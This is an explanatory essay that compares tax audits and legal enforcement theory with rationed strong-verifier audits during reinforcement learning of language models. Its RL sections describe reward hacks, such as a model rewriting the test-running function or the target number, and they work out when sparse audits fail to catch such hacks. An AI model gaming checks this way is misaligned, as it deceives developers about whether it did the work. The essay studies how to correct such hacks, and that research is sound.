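# Sparse, costly enforcement: audit rates in law and limited review budgets in reinforcement learning

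## Why few cases are checked, and when that can still deter

Sparse enforcement means upholding a rule by inspecting a small share of the cases it covers and penalizing the violations found. Tax agencies, factory inspectorates and traffic police all do this. According to economists, who have studied the practice since the 1960s, its success depends on the chance of catching a violator and the size of the penalty. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some high scores come from cheating, but experts can read only a small fraction of the attempts.

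The arithmetic of the economic theory applies to training almost unchanged, but the theory describes people who foresee a penalty and hold back. A penalty in training changes a model whether or not the model foresees it.

An audit is a costly check of a single case (a tax return, a factory, one attempt by a model) that reveals any violation in it. The audit rate p is the probability that a given case is audited.

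### The cost of looking

Governments could enforce most laws far more fully than they do. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that with enough police a state could identify almost every speeding car. But police cost money, so a society settles for the degree of compliance it believes it can afford. Even serious crime often goes unpunished. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that founded the modern theory, reported that about 13% of the burglaries known to American police in 1960 led to a finding of guilt and 2.4% to a prison term. Tax agencies examine a much smaller share of returns than that.

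In training, reviewers' time is scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a language model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, on programming problems. Each of the 40 training steps used 16 problems with 16 responses to each, for a total of 10,240 responses. Each response is one complete attempt, called an episode or rollout. A specialist who spent fifteen minutes on each would need 2,560 hours, more than a working year, to review this one short run. The model's rule for choosing what to write or do next is its policy, which training adjusts.

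Since nobody can read everything, developers let a program do the scoring. A weak verifier is a cheap automatic check that runs on every episode, such as a handful of tests for a piece of code, and some wrong responses pass it. A strong verifier is more reliable and more expensive, so it runs on only some episodes. It might be a full test suite or an expert's reading, and running it is what an audit amounts to in training. (The strong verifier in Li and colleagues' own experiments was in fact cheap. They rationed it in order to study rationing.)

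A hack is a response that passes the weak verifier without doing the intended task. In the programming environment just described, the model can write its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader then executes that version. In a second environment, the task is to reach a target number by combining given numbers, but the model can rewrite the target instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the wider phenomenon: a measured reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the reward the designer cared about. One of their examples is a household robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic, which scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a narrower sense that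 suits audits, in which a hack is a single wrong response that the verifier accepts. Such a response gets the same reward as a correct one, so training strengthens both.

### Becker's condition

Becker treated crime as a choice under risk. A person compares the expected utility of an offense with what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If the offense yields a gain Y, the probability of conviction is p, and conviction costs the offender f, then the expected utility is

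p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

A person who is indifferent to risk, and so cares only about averages, is deterred when p × f, the chance of punishment times the fine, exceeds the gain from the offense. In Stigler's illustration of this deterrence condition, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine makes an expected punishment of $100, which is enough to deter anyone who stands to gain less than $100. If the chance falls to one in a hundred, the fine has to rise to $10,000 to have the same effect.

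Enforcement seems as if it could be almost free when deterrence depends only on the product of the probability of punishment, p, and the fine, f. Detection requires police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. Becker therefore concluded that a government facing risk-neutral offenders could lower p toward zero, raise f in proportion, and save on police without causing more offenses.

In their survey *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the companion rule for a fixed p. If an act does harm h, the fine should be h/p, so that the average fine equals the harm. They trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The rule isn't meant to stop every violation, since someone whose gain exceeds the harm will still commit the act and pay. They add that the best policy leaves some harmful acts undeterred, because deterring the last few would cost more in enforcement than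 it would save in harm.

How well a larger penalty f makes up for a lower chance of detection p depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Judges in Becker's day commonly held that certainty of detection matters more than severity of punishment. In his model, that is true only of offenders who like risk, so halving p and doubling f deters them less. The same change has the opposite effect on people who dislike risk, since a rare, heavy penalty deters them more than its average suggests.

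### Why penalties have ceilings

No legal system takes the trade of fewer checks for larger penalties to its limit, and the most obvious obstacle is that people can pay only so much. In one study that Becker cited, about half of those convicted of misdemeanors could not pay their fines. Courts can imprison people who cannot pay, but prison costs the state money as well as harming the prisoner. In theory, a fine could equal everything a person owns. But Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, found that when wealth differs between people, the best fine is generally below what the richest could pay and may be below what most could pay.

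Harsher penalties can also lower p. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and that English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalty for the lesser crimes to which it applied. People also regard a ruinous penalty for a minor act as unfair, and if the public will accept only proportionate fines, an agency that wants the same deterrence must audit more. Proportionate penalties also help deter serious violations, because if small violations already carry the maximum penalty, no harsher penalty is left to deter large ones. Stigler gave the example of a thief who would lose his hand for stealing five dollars, and so might as well steal $5,000.

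Then there are the innocent. Suppose that courts wrongly acquit a share e₁ of the guilty people who come before them and wrongly convict a share e₂ of the innocent. Staying honest now carries an expected fine of its own, and what deters is the difference between the two expected fines. Polinsky and Shavell's survey makes the comparison, from which it follows that a violation pays when the gain exceeds

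p × (1 − e₁ − e₂) × f.

Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions weaken deterrence equally. If each error rate is 10%, the fine must be a quarter larger to deter as before, and the wrongly convicted pay the larger fine too. Of the limits on raising penalties, I think this one has the most direct counterpart in training, where a mistaken audit with a huge penalty would teach the model to avoid correct work.

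### The same condition in rewards

Let a hack that escapes audit earn reward a, an ordinary failure earn b, and a hack that an audit has caught earn c, the correction value. On average a hack then earns (1 − p)a + pc. Hacking pays less than failing only when

p > (a − b)/(a − c).

The numerator, a − b, is the gain from hacking instead of failing. The denominator, a − c, is the loss from being caught, since a caught hack receives c instead of a. Multiplying out gives p(a − c) > a − b, which is Becker's condition in different notation. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this form of the condition to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. Their "deterrence margin" is the audit probability times the gap between the reward for a good answer and the reward for a caught bad one, minus the extra gain from a bad answer.

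Suppose an undetected hack earns a reward of a = 1, honest work earns b = 0, and a caught hack earns c = −1. A developer would then have to audit more than half of all hacks to deter them. At an audit rate of 1%, c would have to be below −99.

These figures assume that the model will fail if it doesn't hack. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, its average reward is sa + (1 − s)b, and the threshold falls to (1 − s)(a − b)/(a − c). The table shows the value that c must be below when a = 1 and b = 0.

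| Audit rate | Honest attempts never succeed | Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | −9 | −1 |
| 1% | −99 | −19 |
| 0.1% | −999 | −199 |

Competence therefore helps a good deal. With c = −1 and 1% audits, honest attempts still have a higher expected reward than cheating if they succeed more than 98% of the time. On hard tasks, where s is small, this benefit mostly disappears.

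Legal fines are limited by what offenders can pay and what juries will accept. Penalties in a training program have neither limit, so a penalty of −99 seems easy to impose, but whether it works depends on how training turns rewards into changes in the model. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group contains one hack with a reward of 1 and three failures with rewards of 0. The average is 0.25, so the hack has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If an audit catches the hack and changes its reward to −1, the average becomes −0.25 and every sign flips, leaving the hack at −0.75 and each failure at +0.25.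 If the audit only reduced the hack's reward to 0, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

For advantages of this plain kind, Li and colleagues proved that audits affect the expected update only through the product of each hack's audit probability and the change in its reward. The same product appears in the risk-neutral case, and it suggests that a rare, very large penalty should work as well as a frequent, mild one. Inverse-propensity weighting, a statistical method, sets the size of the penalty by dividing an audited case's correction by its audit probability, so that the average equals that of auditing everything. To imitate a full audit with c = −1 at a 1% audit rate, a caught hack has to receive a reward of 1 − 2/0.01 = −199. The fine of h/p follows the same logic.

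Many GRPO runs divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which defeats the strategy of making up for rare audits with extreme penalties. A larger penalty also raises the standard deviation. Li and colleagues showed that in a group of K responses the normalized advantage can never fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16. As the penalty on one response grows, the advantages of the other fifteen all approach +0.25, including those of any hacks that escaped audit.

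The effect is strongest for a lone hack among fifteen failures. Its advantage is +3.75 if it isn't audited and −3.75 at worst if it is, whether the penalty is −1 or −1,000. The expected advantage therefore turns negative only when the audit probability p exceeds 1/2, and no penalty can lower that threshold. Not dividing by the standard deviation removes this limit, but the correction then comes as a rare and very large step, and training programs commonly clip large steps.

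### A correction in place of a threat

Deterrence in Becker's sense acts on people who have not yet offended. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people act on the probability and penalty they perceive. So extra inspections may achieve little until people hear about them, and an agency may keep its audit rate secret, hoping people will overestimate it.

A training update can change a model's behavior without any such belief. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is best understood as shaping the computations inside a network, and that it is a mistake to assume the trained network will value reward for its own sake. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues call a behavior "incentivized" when the training signal raises its probability, without implying that the model reasons about rewards.

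The mechanism is easy to write down. Suppose training takes a small step of size η on a response y to prompt x, with advantage A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other response y′ to another prompt x′ then changes by

η × A × [∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′)],

where π is the policy and ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that most increases each log-probability. The bracket is large and positive when the same parameters drive both responses, as one would expect of two instances of the same trick. A caught hack has a negative A, and its update lowers the probability of similar responses everywhere, including in episodes that nobody will ever audit. This is what stands in for fear. It also reaches further than a fine does, because every episode comes from one policy, whereas a fined firm's competitors have to hear about the fine and draw their own conclusions.

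When a hack gets through, the same formula works against the developer. The hack's A is usually positive, and the update then raises the probability of similar hacks just as broadly. Moya and colleagues show that, because responses share parameters, pushing down the audited hacks also changes the probability of correct responses, and the change can go in either direction. If a hack and a correct solution have much in common, correcting the hack can make both less likely.

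A taxpayer can file honestly for forty years out of worry about an audit that never comes. In ordinary training, the threat of an audit has no such effect, because a penalty changes the model's parameters only after the model commits a violation and an audit catches it. A model that has learned about its own training and anticipates review could be an exception.

### How often an audit finds anything

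If 0.5% of the episodes in a batch of 10,000 are hacks, the batch contains 50 hacks. Randomly auditing 1% of episodes means about 100 audits, which catch an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 hacks. The probability that all 50 escape is 0.99 to the power 50, so in about 61% of such batches the audits find no hacks and training proceeds as if there were none.

Over two batches, a developer can expect one caught hack and 99 uncaught ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, each uncaught hack gains 1 over a failure, and the single caught one must cancel all 99, which gives the figure of −99. The ratio of uncaught to caught hacks does not depend on how common hacks are. If hacks become ten times rarer, reinforcement and correction both shrink tenfold, but a correction then comes only once every twenty batches on average, and the policy can drift far in between.

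Auditing only responses that passed the weak verifier catches more hacks with the same number of audits, because a hack by definition passes it. Both Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues do this. If 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes pass, the same 100 audits cover 5% of those that pass. The expected number of hacks caught rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the share of batches with no catch falls from 61% to about 8%. Even so, 19 hacks go undetected for each one caught, and c would have to fall below −19 for hacking to earn a lower expected reward than failing.

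## Tax audits in the United States and Denmark

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits about three in every thousand individual returns. At that rate, the deterrence condition implies that nearly everyone would evade taxes, yet Americans pay most of what they owe. Researchers in the United States and Denmark have explained much of this difference, largely by using audits that tax agencies assigned at random.

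### How many returns the IRS audits

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). An audit that closes in 2025 may concern a return from several years earlier, so dividing closed audits by the returns filed that year does not give an audit rate. The IRS may also not collect the full $26.8 billion. Taxpayers disputed the result in 2.5% of the audits, but those disputes covered $12.6 billion, nearly half of the total.

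The IRS conducted about 81% of the closed audits by mail. These audits usually cover a few items on the return, such as a claimed credit, and the IRS asks the taxpayer for documents. The remaining 19% were field audits, which examiners generally conduct in person, and they produced $19.1 billion of the $26.8 billion.

Coverage, the share of returns for a given tax year that the IRS has examined so far, corresponds to p. It takes years to become final because the IRS normally has three years after a return is due to assess more tax. Coverage of individual returns for 2023 is 0.1% and will rise. The table compares 2021, the most recent tax year outside the three-year window, with 2019. It uses the IRS's measure of total positive income, which adds up a filer's income from all sources and ignores losses.

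| Total positive income | Coverage, tax year 2019 | Coverage, tax year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| $1 to $25,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $200,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| All individual returns | 0.3% | 0.3% |

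A filer with more than $10 million of income was about 33 times as likely to be audited for 2021 as one with $100,000. The audit rate also rises slightly at the lowest incomes, where many filers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers made through the tax system. The IRS audited 0.7% of the returns that claimed it. Among corporations with assets of $20 billion or more, the IRS audited 35.9% of returns.

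### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

When an agency loses staff, the number of new audits falls first. The IRS had 27,217 employees in auditing and collection at the end of fiscal 2024, after a hiring drive. That number fell to 19,612 a year later and to 17,517 by January 10, 2026. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) reports these figures from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog. In fiscal 2025 the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals than in the year before, and 27% fewer of individuals with incomes above $400,000. Its division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September.

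Revenue from audits fell by 35%, from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5%, to $93.8 billion, because 87% of it comes from collecting tax that the IRS has already assessed. Treasury officials have since pointed to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Because most of the total comes from these collections, the rise is weak evidence that the agency is finding more hidden income.

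Part of the decline in audits predates the layoffs. The number of partnership audits the IRS opened fell 76%, from 6,709 in fiscal 2023 to 1,589 in fiscal 2025, but most of the drop came in fiscal 2024, while the agency was still hiring. According to Taxgirl, the inspector general's explanations include a reorganization, shifting staff and training delays. The layoffs' full effect on audit coverage will take longer to appear, because the three-year window for auditing 2023 and 2024 returns stays open until 2027 and 2028, and audits opened before the cuts are still closing.

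### Why most people pay anyway

Suppose a taxpayer hides some income and so avoids $1 of tax. If the agency finds out, the taxpayer owes the $1 plus a penalty of θ dollars. For someone indifferent to risk, the deterrence condition is then

p × (1 + θ) > 1.

At an audit rate of 0.3%, θ would have to exceed 332, which means a penalty of $332,000 for evading $1,000. American civil penalties are usually 20% of the underpaid tax, or 75% for fraud. Even the 75% penalty would deter evasion only if p were above 57%.

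The IRS projects that the tax people paid voluntarily and on time for 2022 fell $696 billion short of what they owed. The agency still collected about $4.7 trillion in fiscal 2023, far more than it would have if people had evaded tax on the scale the formula predicts.

Most of the discrepancy disappears if p is the chance of detection by any means, not only by audit. Employers send the IRS a form stating the wages they paid, and banks and brokers do the same for interest and investment income. The IRS received 4.5 billion of these third-party reports in fiscal 2025, and a program compares them with what taxpayers declare. A worker who leaves a salary off a return is therefore very likely to hear from the IRS, even without an audit. The matching program closed 987,460 cases that year, about twice the number of closed audits, and added $5.9 billion in assessments. Employers also withhold tax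 from wages, and withheld tax made up about two-thirds of the individual income tax collected in fiscal 2025, before refunds.

Document matching is like the weak verifier in a training run. It covers every return but misses whatever the documents leave out. If a customer pays a plumber in cash, no form reaches the IRS. Filers who report too little tax account for $539 billion of the $696 billion tax gap, or 77%.

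Targeting raises p as well. The IRS looks for returns that seem wrong, so a person who hides income should face a higher chance of an audit than the average filer. The difference depends on whether the return shows signs of the evasion.

### The Danish experiment

To find out how much third-party reports matter, researchers need to know what people conceal, but ordinary audit records mainly describe people the agency already suspected. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, avoided this problem with an experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen filers in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

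In the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the first round of audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party had also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes concealed only about 2% of their income overall. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers concluded that evasion is low in advanced economies more because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult than because people are morally reluctant to cheat.

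The experiment randomized audits and letters, but not the kind of income people earned. People who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat than people who take salaried jobs. That could explain some of the difference between 0.3% and 37%, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a more than hundredfold difference.

Under the simple theory, a risk-neutral person facing audit rates like the American ones would conceal nearly all the income that nobody else reports, but the Danish audits found that filers concealed only 37% of it. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since auditors miss some hidden income. Honesty, dislike of risk and overestimating the audit rate could each explain why filers declared the rest, and measuring evasion cannot distinguish between these explanations.

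In the second year, people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues concluded that the audit had raised these people's estimate of the chance of detection. The threatening letters also increased self-reported income, and letters that stated a higher audit probability increased it more. It is less certain that taxpayers elsewhere respond to stated odds in this way.

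### What an audit brings in

An audit raises money when a taxpayer pays the tax it uncovered, and it raises more if the taxpayer files more honestly for years afterward. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimated both amounts for the United States from the IRS's internal accounts and records of individual audits.

For returns covering 2010 to 2014, Boning and colleagues found that each dollar of audit spending directly raised $2.17 on average. Auditing richer people costs more, but the additional revenue more than makes up for it. For taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income, each dollar directly raised $3.20.

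They estimated the later effect from audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Targeted audits could be misleading because the agency tends to pick people in a year when their returns look odd, and the next year's return might look more ordinary even without an audit. The later revenue was at least three times what the first audit brought in. With both amounts included, an additional dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th percentile yields more than $12, and a dollar spent on people below the median yields $5. At a ratio of three to one, about $3 of the $12 comes from the audit itself.

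All of this later revenue comes from the people who were audited. Economists call this effect specific deterrence. If audits also make other taxpayers more careful, the full return is higher. Becker's theory is mainly about this wider effect, which is harder to measure because everyone is exposed to it at once.

Boning and colleagues also studied the 40% fall in the number of IRS audits between tax years 2010 and 2014. The lost audits would have had above-average returns, even though one would expect the IRS to drop its least profitable audits first. They would have brought in about as much revenue as the others, and because of economies of scale each would have cost less than the average audit. Cutting an audit therefore saves less than the average cost of an audit.

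If the 2025 cuts follow the same pattern, the eventual loss will be larger than the $3.5 billion fall in annual audit revenue, because most of the money from a missed audit would have arrived in later years. However, the estimates come from a period when the agency was shrinking more gradually, so they may not apply exactly to the 2025 cuts.

### How the IRS chooses returns

The IRS selects most of the returns it audits because it expects to find something wrong. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues call these operational audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). The IRS keeps the details of selection secret so that taxpayers cannot game them, but the methods range from simple rules to statistical risk scores.

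A much smaller program, the National Research Program, selects returns at random. It groups taxpayers by income and by the credits they claim, draws a random sample from each group, and examines the chosen returns almost line by line. The program accounted for about 2% of the returns audited for tax year 2014. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reported that it audited about 15,000 returns a year, or roughly one in 10,000, and that the number had been falling.

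The IRS relies on these research audits to estimate the tax gap. It also uses them to train the Discriminant Function System, a model that scores returns by how likely an audit is to result in a significant adjustment. Returns with high scores are more likely to receive an operational audit. Operational audits are far more numerous than research audits, but the IRS does not use their results to train the model.

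Operational audits have a serious defect as training data because they reveal the truth only about returns that someone already considered worth checking. This is known as the selective labels problem. If a new form of evasion spreads among people whose returns receive low scores, the agency rarely audits them, so it gathers little evidence against them and their scores stay low. Ten times as many targeted audits would not help if they all went to high-scoring returns. In a random sample, every kind of return has a known chance of examination, so the sample can uncover evasion that nobody was looking for. It also shows how often the model is wrong about the returns it scores as safe.

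Much of the burden of random audits falls on people who have done nothing wrong. When Henderson and colleagues simulated random selection, 53% of the audits found less than $200 in additional tax. Critics object to this burden, and an audit that finds nothing can make people less compliant afterward.

Random audits give an unbiased estimate only of the evasion that examiners can detect. The wealthiest taxpayers can afford complicated arrangements, which may hide evasion from examiners, and Henderson and colleagues caution that research audits may measure misreporting at high incomes inaccurately.

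### One set of audits for two purposes

Under the current system, research audits recover relatively little money, and operational audits contribute nothing to the estimate of misreported individual income. Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, asked whether a single set of audits could do both jobs. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, begins with a model that predicts how much additional tax an audit of each return would find. It converts the predictions into scores and sorts the returns into groups with similar scores. To pick a return, the method draws a group at random and then draws one return from that group, with every member equally likely. If λₕ is the average score in group h, the probability of drawing that group is

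λₕ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_H),

where H is the number of groups. A setting called α controls how steeply the scores rise with the predictions. When α is large, audits concentrate on the returns that look most profitable. When it is close to zero, the scores are nearly equal and the audits spread out. (The method can also reserve some audits for the very highest predictions.)

Because the method fixes the odds in advance, the agency knows each return's chance of selection and can correct for the uneven sampling. The correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which survey statisticians know as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Leaving aside the survey weights in the IRS data, the estimated average for a population of N returns is

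(1/N) × Σ rᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the audited returns, rᵢ is the additional tax found on return i, and pᵢ is the probability that the method would select it.

For example, suppose that 100 risky returns each conceal $2,000 of tax and 900 ordinary returns each conceal $100. The true average is $290. The agency audits half of the risky returns and 5% of the ordinary ones, or 50 and 45 audits. The plain average across those audits is $1,100, almost four times the true figure. Dividing each result by its audit probability counts each audited risky return twice and each audited ordinary return twenty times. The total is then $290,000, which divided by all 1,000 returns gives the correct average of $290.

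With such heavy weights, a single return can greatly change the estimate. If one of the 45 ordinary returns turned out to conceal $20,000, it would add $400,000 to the estimated total and more than double it. Henderson and colleagues therefore included an option to set a minimum probability for every group, which limits how large a weight can become.

They tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results the IRS already knew. In each simulated year, a selection rule could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. The choices in the first two years were random, and results arrived after a delay, as they do in practice. The researchers ran each rule 20 times on different subsets of the data. In the table below, systematic error is how far the estimates, pooled over the 20 runs, were from the true average, and spread is how much the estimates varied from run to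 run.

| Selection rule | Additional tax found | Systematic error | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, smaller spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
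| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits. The revenue differences among the first four rows are within the margin of error, so the method gave up little or no revenue for an unbiased estimate. The rule that always audited the returns with the highest predictions did well on revenue but estimated the population poorly, because its estimate came from a model trained mostly on the returns it had selected.

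An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any particular year. Combining systematic error and spread (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. The typical error is only about 10% for the biased estimate from the rule that mixed high predictions with some random audits and used a model to estimate the rest.

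The case for the unbiased method is that an agency cannot measure its model's bias without random audits for comparison. A bias can also persist from year to year, while random errors tend to cancel out. Henderson and colleagues add that many public agencies must produce estimates with a statistical guarantee, which model-based estimates lack.

The simulation may overstate how well the rule that only follows predictions would perform. Its pool of returns was a random sample that changed every year, so the audits covered a variety of returns even without deliberate exploration. In the full population, with far more returns to choose from, the same rule could leave whole classes of taxpayers unaudited. The simulated taxpayers also could not react to the rule, whereas real evaders might learn which returns it tends to select.

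### Racial disparities in selection

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record taxpayers' race or use it in its selection models. They studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014, when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. They estimated race from names and neighborhoods. Such estimates are often wrong for individuals, so the researchers calculated a range for the disparity and checked their assumptions against a smaller set of taxpayers who had stated their race in other government records.

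Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants at a higher rate than most other filers, but that explains only part of the disparity. Among EITC claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*, Black taxpayers made up 21% of EITC claimants and 43% of the claimants audited. Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants into ten groups by the amount of tax they had underreported and found a higher audit rate for Black claimants in every group, so larger underreporting does not explain the gap.

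Much of the disparity came from what the IRS chose to look for. Its main program for auditing EITC claimants targets returns that claim too much in credits, often because a child listed on the return does not meet the legal requirements. Returns from Black taxpayers appear more likely to contain errors of that kind. But the claimants who underreport the most tax are disproportionately not Black, and they tend to have business income, which they understate so heavily that they seem poor enough to qualify for the credit. A model that selects returns only for excess credits gives these claimants low priority, since most of the tax they avoid is on the hidden income.

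The choice of target did not fully explain the disparity, which was larger than the difference in excess credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the information available to the model, such as records related to child custody, may predict errors better for some groups than for others. Their evidence for this is only suggestive because the IRS keeps the model confidential.

To test the effect of the target, the researchers simulated a rule that seeks the largest total underreporting from any source and compared it with one that seeks excess credits. They used nearly 72,000 random audits, which showed what an examiner would find on returns of every kind, because records of past operational audits contain few of the returns that a different rule would have picked. Under the rule based on total underreporting, the audit rate for Black claimants fell below the rate for other claimants.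 The same number of audits also uncovered more unpaid tax, but the average audit cost more because more audits involved checking business income and deductions.

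## Warning letters to firms in Uruguay and fines in the laboratory

Danish taxpayers declared most of the income that nobody else reported, although the simple theory implies that they would have gained by hiding it. They may have calculated the odds and overestimated the chance of an audit, or the thought of an audit may have alarmed them whatever the odds. The difference matters to an agency that cuts its audit rate, because alarm might persist after the cut. A field experiment in Uruguay tested the two explanations by telling firms their odds of being audited. Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond when they learn about enforcement from the fines themselves.

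### What a calculating firm would do

The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, applies Becker's theory to a tax return. A firm with income Y owes tax T and decides how much of that tax, e, to evade. If no audit comes, the firm keeps e. If one does, the firm pays e after all, plus a penalty of θ times e. It chooses e to maximize

(1 − p) × U(Y − T + e) + p × U(Y − T − θe),

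where U is the utility of the money it has left. Raising either p or θ lowers the best choice of e. A firm that learns that audits are more common than it thought should therefore pay more tax, and a firm that learns they are rarer should pay less.

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to test this prediction in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2019). They studied small and medium-sized firms that pay value-added tax (VAT), which a firm collects on its sales and pays to the government after subtracting the VAT on its purchases. Uruguayan invoices were on paper at the time, and the authority could check them only by auditing the firm. The threat of an audit therefore mattered much more to these firms than to an American or Danish employee whose employer reports every payment.

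### The letters

In August 2015 the authority sent certified letters to the firms' owners. The baseline letter described the authority's work, including its routine inspections, and asked firms to meet their obligations. The other letters added one paragraph. The table shows how many firms received each letter and how much more VAT they paid than firms that received the baseline letter.

| Added paragraph | Firms | First year | Second year |
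|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2,064 | | |
| The chance of an audit and the usual penalty | 10,272 | +7.0% | About half as large |
| Evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% | About half as large |
| What public services less evasion would pay for | 2,017 | +5.1% | +0.4% |

To test the model, the researchers needed to give similar firms different audit odds, but they could not invent figures. For each letter with audit statistics, they drew fifty similar firms at random and quoted the audit rate and average penalty from that sample. Samples this small vary a good deal by luck, so the stated chance of an audit within three years ranged from 2% to 25%, with an average of 11.7%, and the stated penalty ranged from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax, with an average of 30.6%.

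At average audit and penalty rates, evading a dollar of tax costs a firm about 15 cents in expectation, so the basic model predicts that firms will evade all their taxes. Actual VAT evasion in Uruguay is 26%, according to one estimate.

The authority sent letters directly threatening audits to a separate group of 4,048 firms that it considered high-risk. It told half of them that it would audit 25% of the group in the following year, and it told the other half 50%. It committed itself to auditing at those rates.

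### Higher odds did not bring in more tax

The letter with audit statistics increased the tax firms paid by 7%. If the firms had been evading at the national rate of 26%, they were paying $74 of every $100 they owed, and the increase was about $5 of the missing $26, a reduction in evasion of about 20%. Bergolo and colleagues put the reduction at 27% because they divided 7 by 26, but the 7% is a share of the tax paid and the 26% is a share of the tax owed. Payments of other taxes rose by 8.6%, so firms were not simply moving their evasion from one tax to another.

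The firms' beliefs, however, had moved in the opposite direction from the one the model required. Nine months after the letters, a survey asked owners how likely an audit was within three years. Owners who had received no information about audits guessed 40.7% on average, more than three times the true rate, while those who had received the statistics guessed 35.2%. The letter had partly corrected an overestimate, which would have led a calculating firm to evade more. Both groups' guesses about the penalty were close to the true average. The survey covered only 502 firms, and some owners may have given lower odds because they had stopped evading and so expected less attention from auditors.

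The audit probabilities and penalties stated in the letters provide a stronger test, because they were randomly assigned among similar firms. Each additional percentage point of stated audit probability changed VAT payments by −0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54% to +0.41%. Bergolo and colleagues also adjusted the model to match the 26% evasion rate by assuming that firms faced a further 57.5% chance of detection by other means. The adjusted model predicts that payments rise by 4.5% per point of audit probability and 3.4% per point of penalty, but the measured change per point of penalty was −0.03%. Some owners surely skimmed the letter or doubted its figures, but the data would reject the model even if a one-point difference in the letter had moved firms' beliefs by only a tenth of a point.

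The results of threatening high-risk firms with audits are less conclusive. By the central estimate, firms that faced a 50% chance of an audit paid about 5% more than firms that faced a 25% chance. This difference could be due to chance, but it is about as large as the effect of the public-services letter. So the experiment shows that firms respond far less to the odds of an audit than the model predicts, but it doesn't show that they ignore those odds.

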